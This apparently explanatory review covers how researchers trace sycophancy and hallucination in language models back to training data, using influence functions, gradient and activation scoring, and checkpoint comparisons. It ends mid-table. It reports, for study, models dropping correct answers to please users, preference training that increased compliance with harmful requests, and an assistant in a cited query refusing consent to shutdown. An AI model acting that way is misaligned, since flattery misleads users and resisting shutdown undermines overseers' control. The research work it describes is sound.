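# Tracing sycophancy and hallucination in language models to their training data

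## What does it mean to trace a model's behaviour to its training data?

Sycophancy and hallucination are two widely studied faults in the answers of large language models. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice less sound. A hallucination, which some researchers prefer to call a confabulation, is a false statement that a model presents as fact. To find out why these faults occur, researchers examine the web text, example answers, human ratings and automatic checks that the models learned from. Estimating how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour is called training data attribution.

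Suppose a user asks a model whether 7411 is prime, and the model correctly answers that it is. The user replies, "I think it's divisible by 7," and the model agrees. The model's second answer is sycophantic. In an example of hallucination from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a user asks about a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse, and the model describes the shop and its unusual collection of novels, although no such shop exists.

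It is not obvious what would count as the source of either answer. The bookstore does not exist, so no document about it can have supplied the description. Something else in training must have made a fluent description more likely than "I don't know that shop". In the prime number example, the model had just given the right answer, then abandoned it after an objection that offered no reason. A web page with a mistake about 7411 would not explain that change.

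### What counts as sycophancy and as hallucination

Sycophancy comes in several kinds, which may have different causes. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three published tests that cover the main kinds. The first measures sycophantic agreement, which means dropping a correct answer because the user objects. The model answers mathematical and medical questions, then receives rebuttals that escalate from a simple objection to one with citations. The score is how often it moves from a right answer to a wrong one. The second measures opinion matching. The user describes their background and convictions, asks a question about politics, philosophy or language technology, and offers two stances. The score is how often the model picks the one that fits the user's views. The third measures social validation in advice. Some of its material comes from a Reddit forum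 where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. One version tells the same quarrel from each side, so a model that absolves both tellers is siding with whoever asks.

Agreement is not itself a fault, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only inappropriate agreement, where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a user's objection may also contain real evidence, in which case changing the answer can be a rational update. A model also has an even chance of guessing a yes-or-no question about primes correctly, so a later change of answer does not necessarily mean that it abandoned something it knew. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) deals with this by analysing only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. If a test mixes sycophancy with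 ignorance, tracing its results will lead to the wrong training data.

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations into three types by what the pretraining data contained. In the first, the data contained the correct fact but the model still got it wrong, as often happens when models misreport where US senators studied. The model may never have learned the fact, even though it was in the data. In the second, the data contained the error itself or a true statement that misleads out of context. For example, a model may import a software package that does not exist publicly because the name appears in someone's private code. In the third, the data contained neither the correct fact nor the error.

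Researchers disagree about which false outputs count as hallucinations. Bang and colleagues reserve the word for output that conflicts with the training data or the user's input. On their view, a model whose knowledge ends in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics is out of date but has not hallucinated. This distinction helps in choosing remedies, but it is awkward for tracing causes because it excludes falsehoods that a model simply repeats from its training text, while still including hallucinations that result from contradictory or noisy text. A broader definition that covers both is better for tracing. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) makes a different distinction, reserving "confabulation" for errors that recur however the question is phrased. An error that disappears when the question is rephrased shows that the model had the knowledge,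 which a search of the corpus cannot establish.

### What enters the model at each stage

Developers train a model in stages that use different data and different criteria for success. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Stage | Material | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A huge body of text, mostly from the web | How well the model predicts the next token |
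| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Prompts paired with answers to imitate | How closely the model reproduces the given answer |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers to one prompt, one chosen and one rejected | Whether the model favours the chosen answer or others like it |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | Prompts; the model writes its own answers | Whether an automatic check finds the final answer correct |

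Preference training uses comparisons in which a paid rater, an ordinary user or another language model chose one answer over another. It has two common forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on the comparisons to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model towards higher scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the likelihood of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

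Real pipelines don't separate the training stages as cleanly as the table does. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) then describes a midtraining stage of 100 billion tokens, to which the team deliberately added instruction data and worked reasoning. The base model had therefore been trained on assistant-style material before SFT began, so a researcher who finds sycophancy in it can't assume that it came from web text. The team also extended the reinforcement learning stage to general chat, where few prompts have a single correct answer.

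The training stages differ greatly in size. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) counts 4,575 billion tokens of pretraining data for an earlier model, OLMo 2 32B Instruct, and 1.6 billion tokens, about 0.03% of the total, for SFT, preference training and RLVR combined. These small later stages train the model directly on how to answer a user, so we shouldn't infer their influence from their size.

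### Four kinds of answer

A model's behaviour can sometimes be traced to a single document or training example. Ai2 (2026) reports that the interpretability company Goodfire found preference training had made Olmo more likely to comply with harmful requests, and traced part of the change to individual preference pairs whose chosen response favoured compliance. A behaviour can also be traced to a dataset, such as one collection of chats within the SFT mix, or to a training stage. To trace it to a stage, researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training.

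A behaviour may also be traced to the feedback signal, meaning what the raters, the reward model or the automatic check favoured, regardless of the prompts used. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested one such signal by training a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against an automated judge whose grading rubric either emphasised or suppressed a value such as supportiveness or empathy. After 1,000 steps, the rubrics that emphasised these values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The team had picked values likely to favour sycophancy, so the result shows that the feedback signal can increase sycophancy, but not how much it does so in ordinary training.

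Several of these answers can be true at once, and a search for individual examples that cause a behaviour can fail even when the dataset as a whole causes it. For example, preference data may contain only defensible pairs, with the user usually right and the chosen answer usually agreeing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that such a dataset may still teach a broad association between agreement and reward.

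Some of the behaviour also depends on the model's input. Across 14 models, the same team found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Each model's weights were the same with and without the profile, so the profile accounts for the difference between the two answers, although training can explain why the model is susceptible to profiles.

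### The counterfactual standard

All four kinds of answer make the same sort of claim: had this source been absent or different, the behaviour would have been absent or weaker. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, put this into a formula. Let θ be the trained model, q the prompt of interest, and B(q; θ) a number that measures the behaviour, say the probability that the model gives up "prime" after the objection. Now change training example k in some definite way, train again by some definite procedure, and call the new model θ′. The influence of example k is

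I(q, k) = E[ B(q; θ′) − B(q; θ) ]

where E is the average over chance variation in training and testing. If the change was to remove the example, a negative value means that the example had supported the behaviour.

The formula leaves three choices open: how to measure the behaviour, what to do to the example, and how to retrain. Li and colleagues varied these one at a time on an image classifier simple enough for them to compute each quantity accurately. Changing any of the three changed the ranking of training examples. In one comparison, the ranking from a single extra training step was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking from a tiny reweighting followed by full readjustment. Two methods can therefore both be accurate and still identify different examples. The choice of measure is especially questionable for sycophancy because many methods use the model's loss on one particular answer.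 This loss reflects how low a probability the model assigns to that exact wording, which is a poor measure of whether the model gives in to the user.

Removing training examples one at a time can miss the cause of a behaviour. If fifty web pages repeat a false claim, deleting any one of them may change nothing, even though deleting all fifty would correct the error. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) therefore treats removing a whole subset and retraining the model as the ideal, and cautions that picking the examples with the highest individual scores ignores how examples interact.

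*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) observes that retraining a model once per training example is usually infeasible, so researchers use influence functions, which use gradients to estimate each example's effect. The obstacle to retraining is cost. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that a single training run of Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at rental prices. About 47 of those days went on pretraining and its extensions, and nine on everything after. Retraining is therefore far more practical for the late stages or for small models, and claims about the pretraining text must more often rest on indirect evidence.

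### Matches, correlations and retraining tests

The quickest evidence to gather is training text that matches the model's output. OLMoTrace, built by Liu and colleagues, takes about 4.5 seconds to search trillions of tokens of training data for passages that appear word for word in a model's response. Liu and colleagues caution against treating a match as a cause of the output. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), matching works well for memorised facts but does not explain how a model combined several sources into one answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to moral judgments by OLMo 2 and found that 86% of the matched tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in the decision. A decision presumably takes far fewer words than the reasoning, which would explain part of the gap. Still, sycophancy depends on which answer the model gives, and a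 phrase like "you're right" will match many documents that had nothing to do with that answer.

A match with training data also doesn't show that a statement is true. The word "attribution" causes confusion here because it has two meanings. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates contributive attribution, the search for an output's training source, from corroborative attribution, the search for evidence that supports the output. A NASA page may confirm the moon's diameter even if the model never trained on that page. *HART* (Liang, 2026) uses "hallucination attribution" largely in the corroborative sense, retrieving outside evidence that bears on a suspect passage. This helps a reader correct the error but doesn't identify its training source.

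Correlations between data and behaviour are stronger evidence than matches, though some are stronger than others. Yang and colleagues found a pattern in the model's internal activations that corresponds to sycophancy, called a behaviour direction, and measured how strongly each training dataset activates it. They describe high scores as suggestive but not "causally definitive". A dataset might score high merely because its prompts contain many opinions. Comparing checkpoints from before and after a training stage is closer to an experiment, because the earlier checkpoint is the model without that stage. But a stage introduces new data and a new objective at the same time, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

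A retraining test changes the suspected data, trains the model again and measures the behaviour. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, planted false facts in the training data (Canada in place of Italy, for example), removed the ten top-ranked examples for each corrupted entity and retrained. The model then repeated the falsehoods less often, and the drop was larger when attribution methods ranked the examples than when simpler baselines did. Planted errors are easy to trace because a few examples cause the whole effect, but a general tendency to agree may come from thousands of examples that each contribute slightly. Even a clear drop in the behaviour shows only that the removed data contributed to it in that training run, and if there is no drop, other examples may have taught the same behaviour. Removal also shrinks the dataset, so a careful test needs a second model trained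 with the same number of examples removed at random.

### Why the research relies on open models

Outside researchers need a model's training data to trace its behaviour, but the major developers keep theirs secret, as Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) report in *Tracing the Data Trail*. Many companies release a model's weights, but tracing also requires the data, the training recipe and preferably the intermediate checkpoints. Studies therefore often use OLMo and Tülu from Ai2, and SmolLM from Hugging Face. Researchers who lack the original data have to use substitutes. Ravichander and colleagues, for example, searched public web collections in place of the undisclosed corpora of Llama and GPT models, and acknowledge that this limits the accuracy of their attributions.

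Even open pipelines are not always fully open. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining corpus is not public. Open pipelines also make heavy use of synthetic data, which is text generated by a teacher model, and Hohensinner and colleagues warn that this adds a second layer of unknown sources. A trace may end at an answer from a closed model, with no way to find out where that answer came from.

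The larger limitation is that findings from these models may not generalise. Yang and colleagues studied models of 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters, while Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has a trillion. The newest fully open suite, which Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presented on 30 November 2026, ranges from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and is small by design so that researchers with modest computing budgets can use it. Size probably matters for hallucination in particular, because a small model can store fewer facts and may err more often from ignorance. For sycophancy, the training recipe is a bigger concern than size. All three model families in Yang and colleagues' study use DPO or a close variant, and none uses a reward model built from the ratings of a product's own users. If preference training adds little sycophancy to these models, that would not rule out feedback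 as a cause of sycophancy in commercial models, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for excessive flattery.

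## How do researchers score training examples for their effect on a behaviour?

When the training data is open, researchers can score every example for its likely contribution to a behaviour and then read the highest-scoring ones. They use three kinds of method. Text search finds training passages that share wording with the model's answer. Gradient methods estimate how each example changed the model's weights and how that change affected the answer. Activation methods run each example through the model and measure how closely the resulting activations match those that accompany the behaviour.

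### Text search

OLMoTrace first finds every stretch of the model's answer that occurs word for word in the training data. It ignores a stretch if a longer match contains it, and no stretch can run past a full stop or a line break. Scanning trillions of tokens for each phrase would take too long, so Liu and colleagues sorted every position in the corpus in advance by the text that follows it. A phrase then has a place in the sorted list, as a word does in a dictionary, and the entries on either side show how much of the phrase the corpus contains.

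Most answers contain many matches, but few are interesting. OLMoTrace multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or unusual. It keeps one for every 20 tokens of the answer, so an answer of 458 tokens, the average in Liu and colleagues' tests, yields 23. The tool then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, merges overlapping results and ranks the documents with BM25, a search-engine formula that here counts the words each document shares with the user's prompt and the model's answer, giving rare words more weight. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the top document at 1.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

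OLMoTrace is better suited to tracing hallucinated facts than sycophancy. Its filter keeps an invented title because the title contains unusual tokens, but will usually remove "you're right, I apologise" because the words are common. Exact matching also fails when the training text makes the same claim in other words. Code offers a clean test of this, because renaming a variable breaks the match without changing what the program does. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than a method that compares sets of fingerprints. The score measured how near the top the true source ranked.

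### Influence functions

Statisticians devised influence functions in the 1970s to estimate how a fitted model would change if one data point counted for slightly more or less. Let θ be the trained weights, z a training example, L(z, θ) the model's loss on that example, and f(θ) a number that measures the behaviour. If the weight of z in the average training loss changes by a small amount ε, then

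change in f ≈ −ε · ∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) measures how the loss on z would change as each of the model's weights increases, which gives the direction in which z pushes the model. The Hessian, H, is the curvature of the average loss, and it measures how strongly the whole training set resists a push in each direction. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts the push into the distance the weights move, and ∇f(θ) converts that movement into a change in behaviour. Setting ε to −1/N estimates the effect of removing z from a training set of N examples.

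Take a model with a single weight θ, which it predicts in every case, and the training data 1, 1, 1 and 5. With the loss L(z, θ) = ½(θ − z)², the best θ is the mean, 2. We want the effect of removing the 5 on the prediction itself, so f(θ) = θ and ∇f = 1. The gradient of the loss on the 5 is 2 − 5 = −3, the curvature H is 1, and ε is −¼. The estimated change is

−(−¼) × 1 × 1 × (−3) = −0.75

The true change is −1, because the mean of the remaining values, 1, 1 and 1, is 1. The estimate of −0.75 falls short because the formula uses the curvature of all four examples, even though removing one also removes a quarter of the curvature. Dividing −0.75 by the remaining ¾ gives −1. In this toy model, if you remove a share p of the data, the estimate is 1 − p times the true change. The error is negligible when you remove one example in a million, but the estimate is only half the true change when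 you remove a dataset that makes up half the training mix.

The Hessian, H, makes influence hard to calculate for a language model because it has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is 49 quintillion entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation feasible with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the model's layers as independent. Within each layer, it builds the curvature from two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs two matrices of about 1,000 rows each instead of one with a million. EK-FAC then corrects the amount of curvature along each direction that the small matrices define. Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to models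 with up to 52 billion parameters, while the largest models in earlier work had 300 million.

Researchers still needed a gradient for every candidate training example. To save computation, they calculated ∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ once per query and multiplied the result by each example's gradient. They also processed dozens of queries together, so that they could reuse each example's gradient across queries. A third way to save computation was to consider only passages whose words overlapped with the query, but this excludes any text that influenced the answer through different wording.

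Influence functions can find training text that affects a behaviour if no filter removes it. In one query, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training sequences shared short strings with the assistant's answer, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence came from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. Surprisingly, a training passage's estimated influence dropped to nearly zero if it mentioned the same phrases as the query but in the opposite order.

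The formula assumes that training found a single best setting of the weights, which isn't true of language models. Researchers get around this with damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature but changes what the score means. According to Grosse and colleagues, the damped score approximates the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit an example better while keeping its weights and outputs close to where they were. This can differ from the effect of never having trained on the example, and they expect the score to miss complex changes in how the model works. They computed influence only for the pretrained model, although a fine-tuned assistant wrote some of the answers, so their results can't be used to measure what SFT or preference data contributed. This is a serious gap when tracing sycophancy.

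To save computation, Grosse and colleagues also left the model's attention layers out of the calculation. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested the effect of this omission on a tiny language model with about 1.6 million parameters in the layers it analysed. Leaving out the attention layers lowered the accuracy score of the estimates from 0.612 to 0.523.

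### LESS and other gradient comparisons

A cheaper approach drops the Hessian. Suppose the model takes one training step on example z with learning rate η. The loss on another example, z′, then changes by roughly

−η · ∇L(z′, θ) · ∇L(z, θ)

If the loss gradients for a training example z and a test example z′ point the same way, training on z also lowers the loss on z′. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a practical method for choosing the fine-tuning examples that would best teach a given skill. Researchers can use the same calculation to look for examples that teach a fault such as sycophancy, by making z′ a sycophantic answer.

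LESS first fine-tunes the model briefly on a random 5% of the data and saves four checkpoints. It uses LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, equal to less than 2% of the model's size for Llama 2 7B. At each checkpoint, LESS computes a gradient for every training example and compresses it to 8,192 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves the similarities between gradients. It then compares each example's gradient with the average gradient of a few examples of the target skill, and adds up the similarities across checkpoints to get the example's score. Models that Xia and colleagues trained on the top-scoring 5% of the data did better in nearly every case than models trained on a random 5%.

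LESS compares gradients by their angle and ignores their size, because short answers tend to have larger gradients and would otherwise fill the top of the ranking. It also scores each example separately, so two identical examples can both get the same high score, even though the second copy would probably help less than the first.

### Scoring examples by their activations

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers build a behaviour direction from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. They average each answer's activations over its tokens and subtract one average from the other. They then average these differences over many prompts, which removes much of what is specific to any one topic.

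The simplest score projects a training example onto this direction by taking the dot product of the direction and the example's activations. A flattering training answer will score high on a sycophancy direction, but it may teach the model little if the model would have flattered the user anyway. A more careful score, the projection difference, therefore subtracts the activations of the model's own answer to the same prompt:

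score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the behaviour direction, a stands for activations, x is the prompt, y the training answer and y′ the model's own answer.

Preference training pushes the model towards the chosen response in each pair and away from the rejected one, so the natural quantity to score is the chosen response's activations minus the rejected response's. Researchers compare this difference with the behaviour direction by cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths and ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose that activations have only two dimensions and the sycophancy direction is (3, 4), which has length 5.

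| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | Difference | Cosine with (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 6) | (2, 2) | (3, 4) | 1 |
| B | (6, 2) | (1, 2) | (5, 0) | 0.6 |
| C | (1, 5) | (5, 2) | (−4, 3) | 0 |
| D | (2, 2) | (5, 6) | (−3, −4) | −1 |

For pair B, the dot product is 3 × 5 + 4 × 0 = 15, and dividing by 5 × 5 gives 0.6. Pair A pushes the model directly towards sycophancy, pair C has no effect on sycophancy, and pair D, which is pair A with the labels swapped, pushes the model away from sycophancy. Cosine similarity ignores the size of the difference, so a pair with the difference (0.3, 0.4) would also score 1, even though its two responses barely differ.

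Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* applied this method to the 378,000 preference pairs of OLMo 2 7B. During preference training, the model had become more likely to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire built the direction for this behaviour from 150 such requests that the SFT checkpoint refused and the DPO checkpoint answered, taking all the activations from the SFT checkpoint. Adding the direction to the SFT checkpoint's activations made it comply too, but only when the formatting instruction was present. This is good evidence that the direction captures the specific behaviour rather than harmful text in general.

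The highest-scoring pair had a cosine of 0.59 and the lowest −0.63. Both are far from 0, which is where the cosine of unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions usually falls. In the top five pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. The bottom five showed the reverse. Retraining without the top-ranked pairs weakened the behaviour.

### Why a single test answer can mislead

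Suppose a model tells a user that a weak plan for a café is brilliant. Most of the words in its answer are about cafés, rents and menus, and the loss on the answer depends on every word. An influence function applied to that loss may therefore rank training text about cafés above training text that flatters someone.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on malicious opinions. When asked about revenge, the model recommended buying a weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. The researchers grouped the training data by topic and computed each group's influence. Standard influence functions ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences highest, although none of these had much to do with the malice.

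Concept Influence keeps the influence formula but changes the target. In place of the loss on one answer, it uses the strength of a behaviour direction v in the model's activations on a test input x, f(θ) = v · a(x; θ). The score for training example z becomes

∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

For the revenge answer, the top groups now concerned slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Most of their influence came from the malicious half of the training data.

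Kowal and colleagues also derived the activation scores from this formula by simplifying it in stages. They first replaced H⁻¹ with the identity matrix, as if the curvature were the same in every direction. The remaining expression depends on how the weights affect activations on the test input and on the training example, and they replaced that relationship with the identity matrix too. This leaves the dot product of v with the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. They then treated that gradient as proportional to the difference between the activations of the training answer and those of the model's own answer, which gives the projection difference. Dropping the model's own answer gives the plain projection.

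The derivation explains why two such different calculations can pick out similar examples, but its simplifications discard most of the information about how training changes the weights. In Kowal and colleagues' retraining tests, plain projection sometimes failed when the harmful training data, such as maths solutions containing errors, looked nothing like the behaviour it caused.

Besides using a behaviour direction, researchers can avoid depending on one answer by averaging the gradients of several target examples, as LESS does. They can also score the difference between two answers that are identical except for the behaviour. For sycophantic agreement, one answer would keep the claim "7411 is prime" after the user objects, and the other would drop it.

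### Do the top-scoring examples contain the right evidence?

It is hard to tell whether a ranking of training examples is right, because the true source of a behaviour is usually unknown. To address this, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed every sentence they could find that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on what remained. If only the full model learned the pattern or fact, it had presumably learned it from the removed sentences. The researchers then checked whether influence methods ranked those sentences highly when searching a sample of 5 million sentences plus the relevant ones for each fact. They used GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

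The results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the right pattern. The best figure was 51% for two other patterns and 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". For facts, it was 35% in a model trained on general public-domain text and 26% in one trained on Wikipedia. BM25, a simple word-matching formula, found the reflexives perfectly, matched the best influence method on one other pattern and did worse on everything else. K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, was the most consistent of the three gradient methods. Plain gradient similarity, which does not correct for curvature, was the weakest.

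A sentence can help teach a model a fact without stating it. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities, for example Paris without France. A model may well learn from these which names are common answers. Other results look more like artefacts. About 22% of the sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to rescaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text too much weight. LESS makes a similar adjustment to stop short texts from dominating, but such an adjustment can evidently also give some short texts too much weight.

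These figures probably overstate how well the methods would work for sycophancy. The researchers chose patterns that a model plausibly learns from specific sentences, but it may not learn a tendency to agree that way. They also ranked sentences by the difference in influence between a correct sentence and a nearly identical wrong one. For reflexives, ranking by the correct sentence alone was not enough. However, the models were small, and Grosse and colleagues found that influence becomes more abstract in larger ones. The researchers also trained each model only once, which is a weakness because influence scores can change between training runs.

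### Do different methods agree?

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods, which drew on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from separate models, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models of up to 8 billion parameters on five datasets each and had every method score 1,000 random training documents. In one test, they used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, with 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods that used the same kind of information. Between methods that used different kinds, it exceeded 65% only for shared words and text embeddings.

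The ranking of documents therefore depends heavily on the kind of method. Schoenegger and Roth deliberately did not check the rankings by retraining, so their results don't show which method is right. Their manual comparison suggests why the methods differ. Word matching often picked up repeated phrases in prompt templates, while the other methods grouped examples by the behaviour shown in the answer, putting refusals next to statements about a model's knowledge cutoff. For sycophancy, similarity in behaviour is more useful than similarity in wording.

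Even high accuracy on the prediction test can mislead. Influence functions and simpler gradient methods predicted each other's selections well, yet the overall correlation between their rankings was negligible. This may be because the test fits a separate weight for each query, and a negative weight reverses the ranking. Two methods could then pass the test but differ on which documents strengthen a behaviour and which weaken it. Kowal and colleagues found only moderate agreement even between standard influence functions and Concept Influence, which use the same curvature approximation. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.45 on three of their four datasets.

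### Influence can change sign during training

Most methods give each example one score, as if its effect were the same throughout training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, argue that an example can help the model learn something at one point and hinder it later. They trained a small network to list the properties of animals and plants. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, the example "dog" improved its answers about "sparrow". Later, as it learned to tell mammals from birds, "dog" made those answers worse. Retraining without "dog" confirmed the pattern.

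To measure influence at a given checkpoint, Lee and colleagues sample many slightly altered copies of the model. If copies with a low loss on one example also tend to have a low loss on another, learning the first helps with the second. While the model is moving from one stage to the next, some copies belong to the old stage and others to the new. This adds a term to the covariance between the two losses:

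π(1 − π) · (difference in loss on example i) · (difference in loss on example j)

Here π is the share of copies in the old stage, and each difference is the average loss in the old stage minus the average loss in the new. The term is largest when the copies are split evenly between the two stages. If the new stage lowers the loss on one example and raises it on the other, the term is negative and can reverse the sign of the total.

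Lee and colleagues found similar reversals in Pythia, a family of open language models. Very early in training, learning opening brackets helped the model learn closing brackets, and vice versa, but the two began to interfere as the model learned to tell them apart. Methods such as LESS, which add up scores over several checkpoints, could therefore cancel a strong early effect against a strong late one. The sum might still describe the example's total effect correctly without showing when the example mattered. These experiments covered simple categories and the structure of text, so it is still unknown whether examples of agreement ever reverse their effect on sycophancy.

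### What the methods cost

Kowal and colleagues timed four methods on the same 1,000 fine-tuning examples. The times shown for the two gradient methods leave out estimating the curvature, so the full runs would take longer.

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Plain projection | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |

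The difference was about as large on a full preference dataset. Goodfire's activation method took 12 hours on one H100 processor, or about $30, once the direction was ready. A version of LESS adapted to preference pairs took 128 hours, or about $320, and having GPT-5-mini judge every pair cost $500. LESS takes much less time on later targets because it can reuse stored gradients. Xia and colleagues needed 48 hours on an older A100 processor to compute gradients for about 270,000 examples, but could then search them for a new target in under a minute.

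Another way to reduce computation is to record gradients during training, which computes them anyway. Nautiyal (2026) did this in *Traceprop* while fine-tuning a model with 1 billion parameters. It added 2.6% to the training time, compared with 10.7% for the best existing tool. At 6.9 billion parameters, the figures were 11.3% and 27.0%. But when Nautiyal planted backdoors and wrong labels in the training data, gradient attribution was no better at finding them than much simpler measures, such as the size of each example's gradient.

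Even with these savings, gradient and activation methods are practical mainly for fine-tuning and preference data, or for samples of the pretraining text. The training data for OLMo 2 32B Instruct contains about 3.2 billion documents. At the speeds Kowal and colleagues measured, scoring them all on the same hardware would take more than a century with an influence function, and over five years even with plain projection. OLMoTrace can search the whole collection in seconds because it needs no computation by the model.

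## At which stage of training does sycophancy appear?

Scoring training examples takes a lot of compute, so it helps to compare checkpoints first to see which stage of training to search. In stage-by-stage tests from 2026, much of the sycophancy was already present before preference training, which many papers had for years named as the main source. The result depended on the kind of sycophancy and even on the wording of the user's objection.

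### How preference training became the usual suspect

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, gave Anthropic's models a short biography of a user and then a question on which the user's opinion was obvious. Larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, repeated the user's opinion more often. Models without RLHF were about as sycophantic as models with a lot of it. As a possible explanation, the researchers suggested that pretraining text contains many conversations between like-minded people, for example on Reddit.

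In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) first describe this result as showing that RLHF increased sycophancy in these models, and later as showing that it did not reduce sycophancy and sometimes increased it. Their own experiments pointed to instruction tuning, a form of SFT that involves no preference comparisons. They gave the same kind of questions to Google's PaLM models before and after this tuning, and the 8-billion-parameter model repeated the user's opinion 26.0% more often afterward. They suspected that the instruction data did not teach models to tell a user's opinions from a user's instructions. Larger models also repeated the user's opinion more often, perhaps only because they are better at working out which option fits the biography.

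Not all base models (models that have not yet had SFT) behaved this way. In 2023 a blogger reran one of the question sets on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) review this dispute in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* and find that different studies place the origin of sycophancy at pretraining, SFT or preference training. The early results may have differed partly because a base model continues a text instead of answering as an assistant. Whether it agrees with a "Human" in the prompt will depend on the conversations in its pretraining data, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published that data.

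The argument that preference training causes sycophancy came from measurements made during reinforcement learning. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), a 52-billion-parameter model became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's stated taste and to adopt an answer the user suggested, but its tendency to repeat a user's mistake showed no clear trend. These results, together with evidence that human raters sometimes prefer agreeable answers, made the explanation plausible. But a rise during reinforcement learning doesn't show how sycophantic the model was beforehand, and Yang and colleagues note that later papers often repeated the explanation without testing earlier checkpoints.

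### Three model families, checkpoint by checkpoint

Yang and colleagues ran their three tests on every released checkpoint of SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. For the pushback test, they drew 500 school mathematics questions and 500 medical questions. GPT-5.5 invented a wrong answer to each question and some support for it, and the user's message always named that answer. The messages applied four levels of pressure, each once before the question and once after the model's answer, which made eight messages per question.

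The opinion test uses the questions from Perez and colleagues, and a model that ignored the user's views would score about 50%. The social score averages how often the model does each of four things: validates the user's feelings when giving ordinary advice, avoids direct guidance when giving such advice, validates people whom a Reddit forum judged to be in the wrong, and accepts a questionable premise.

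| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
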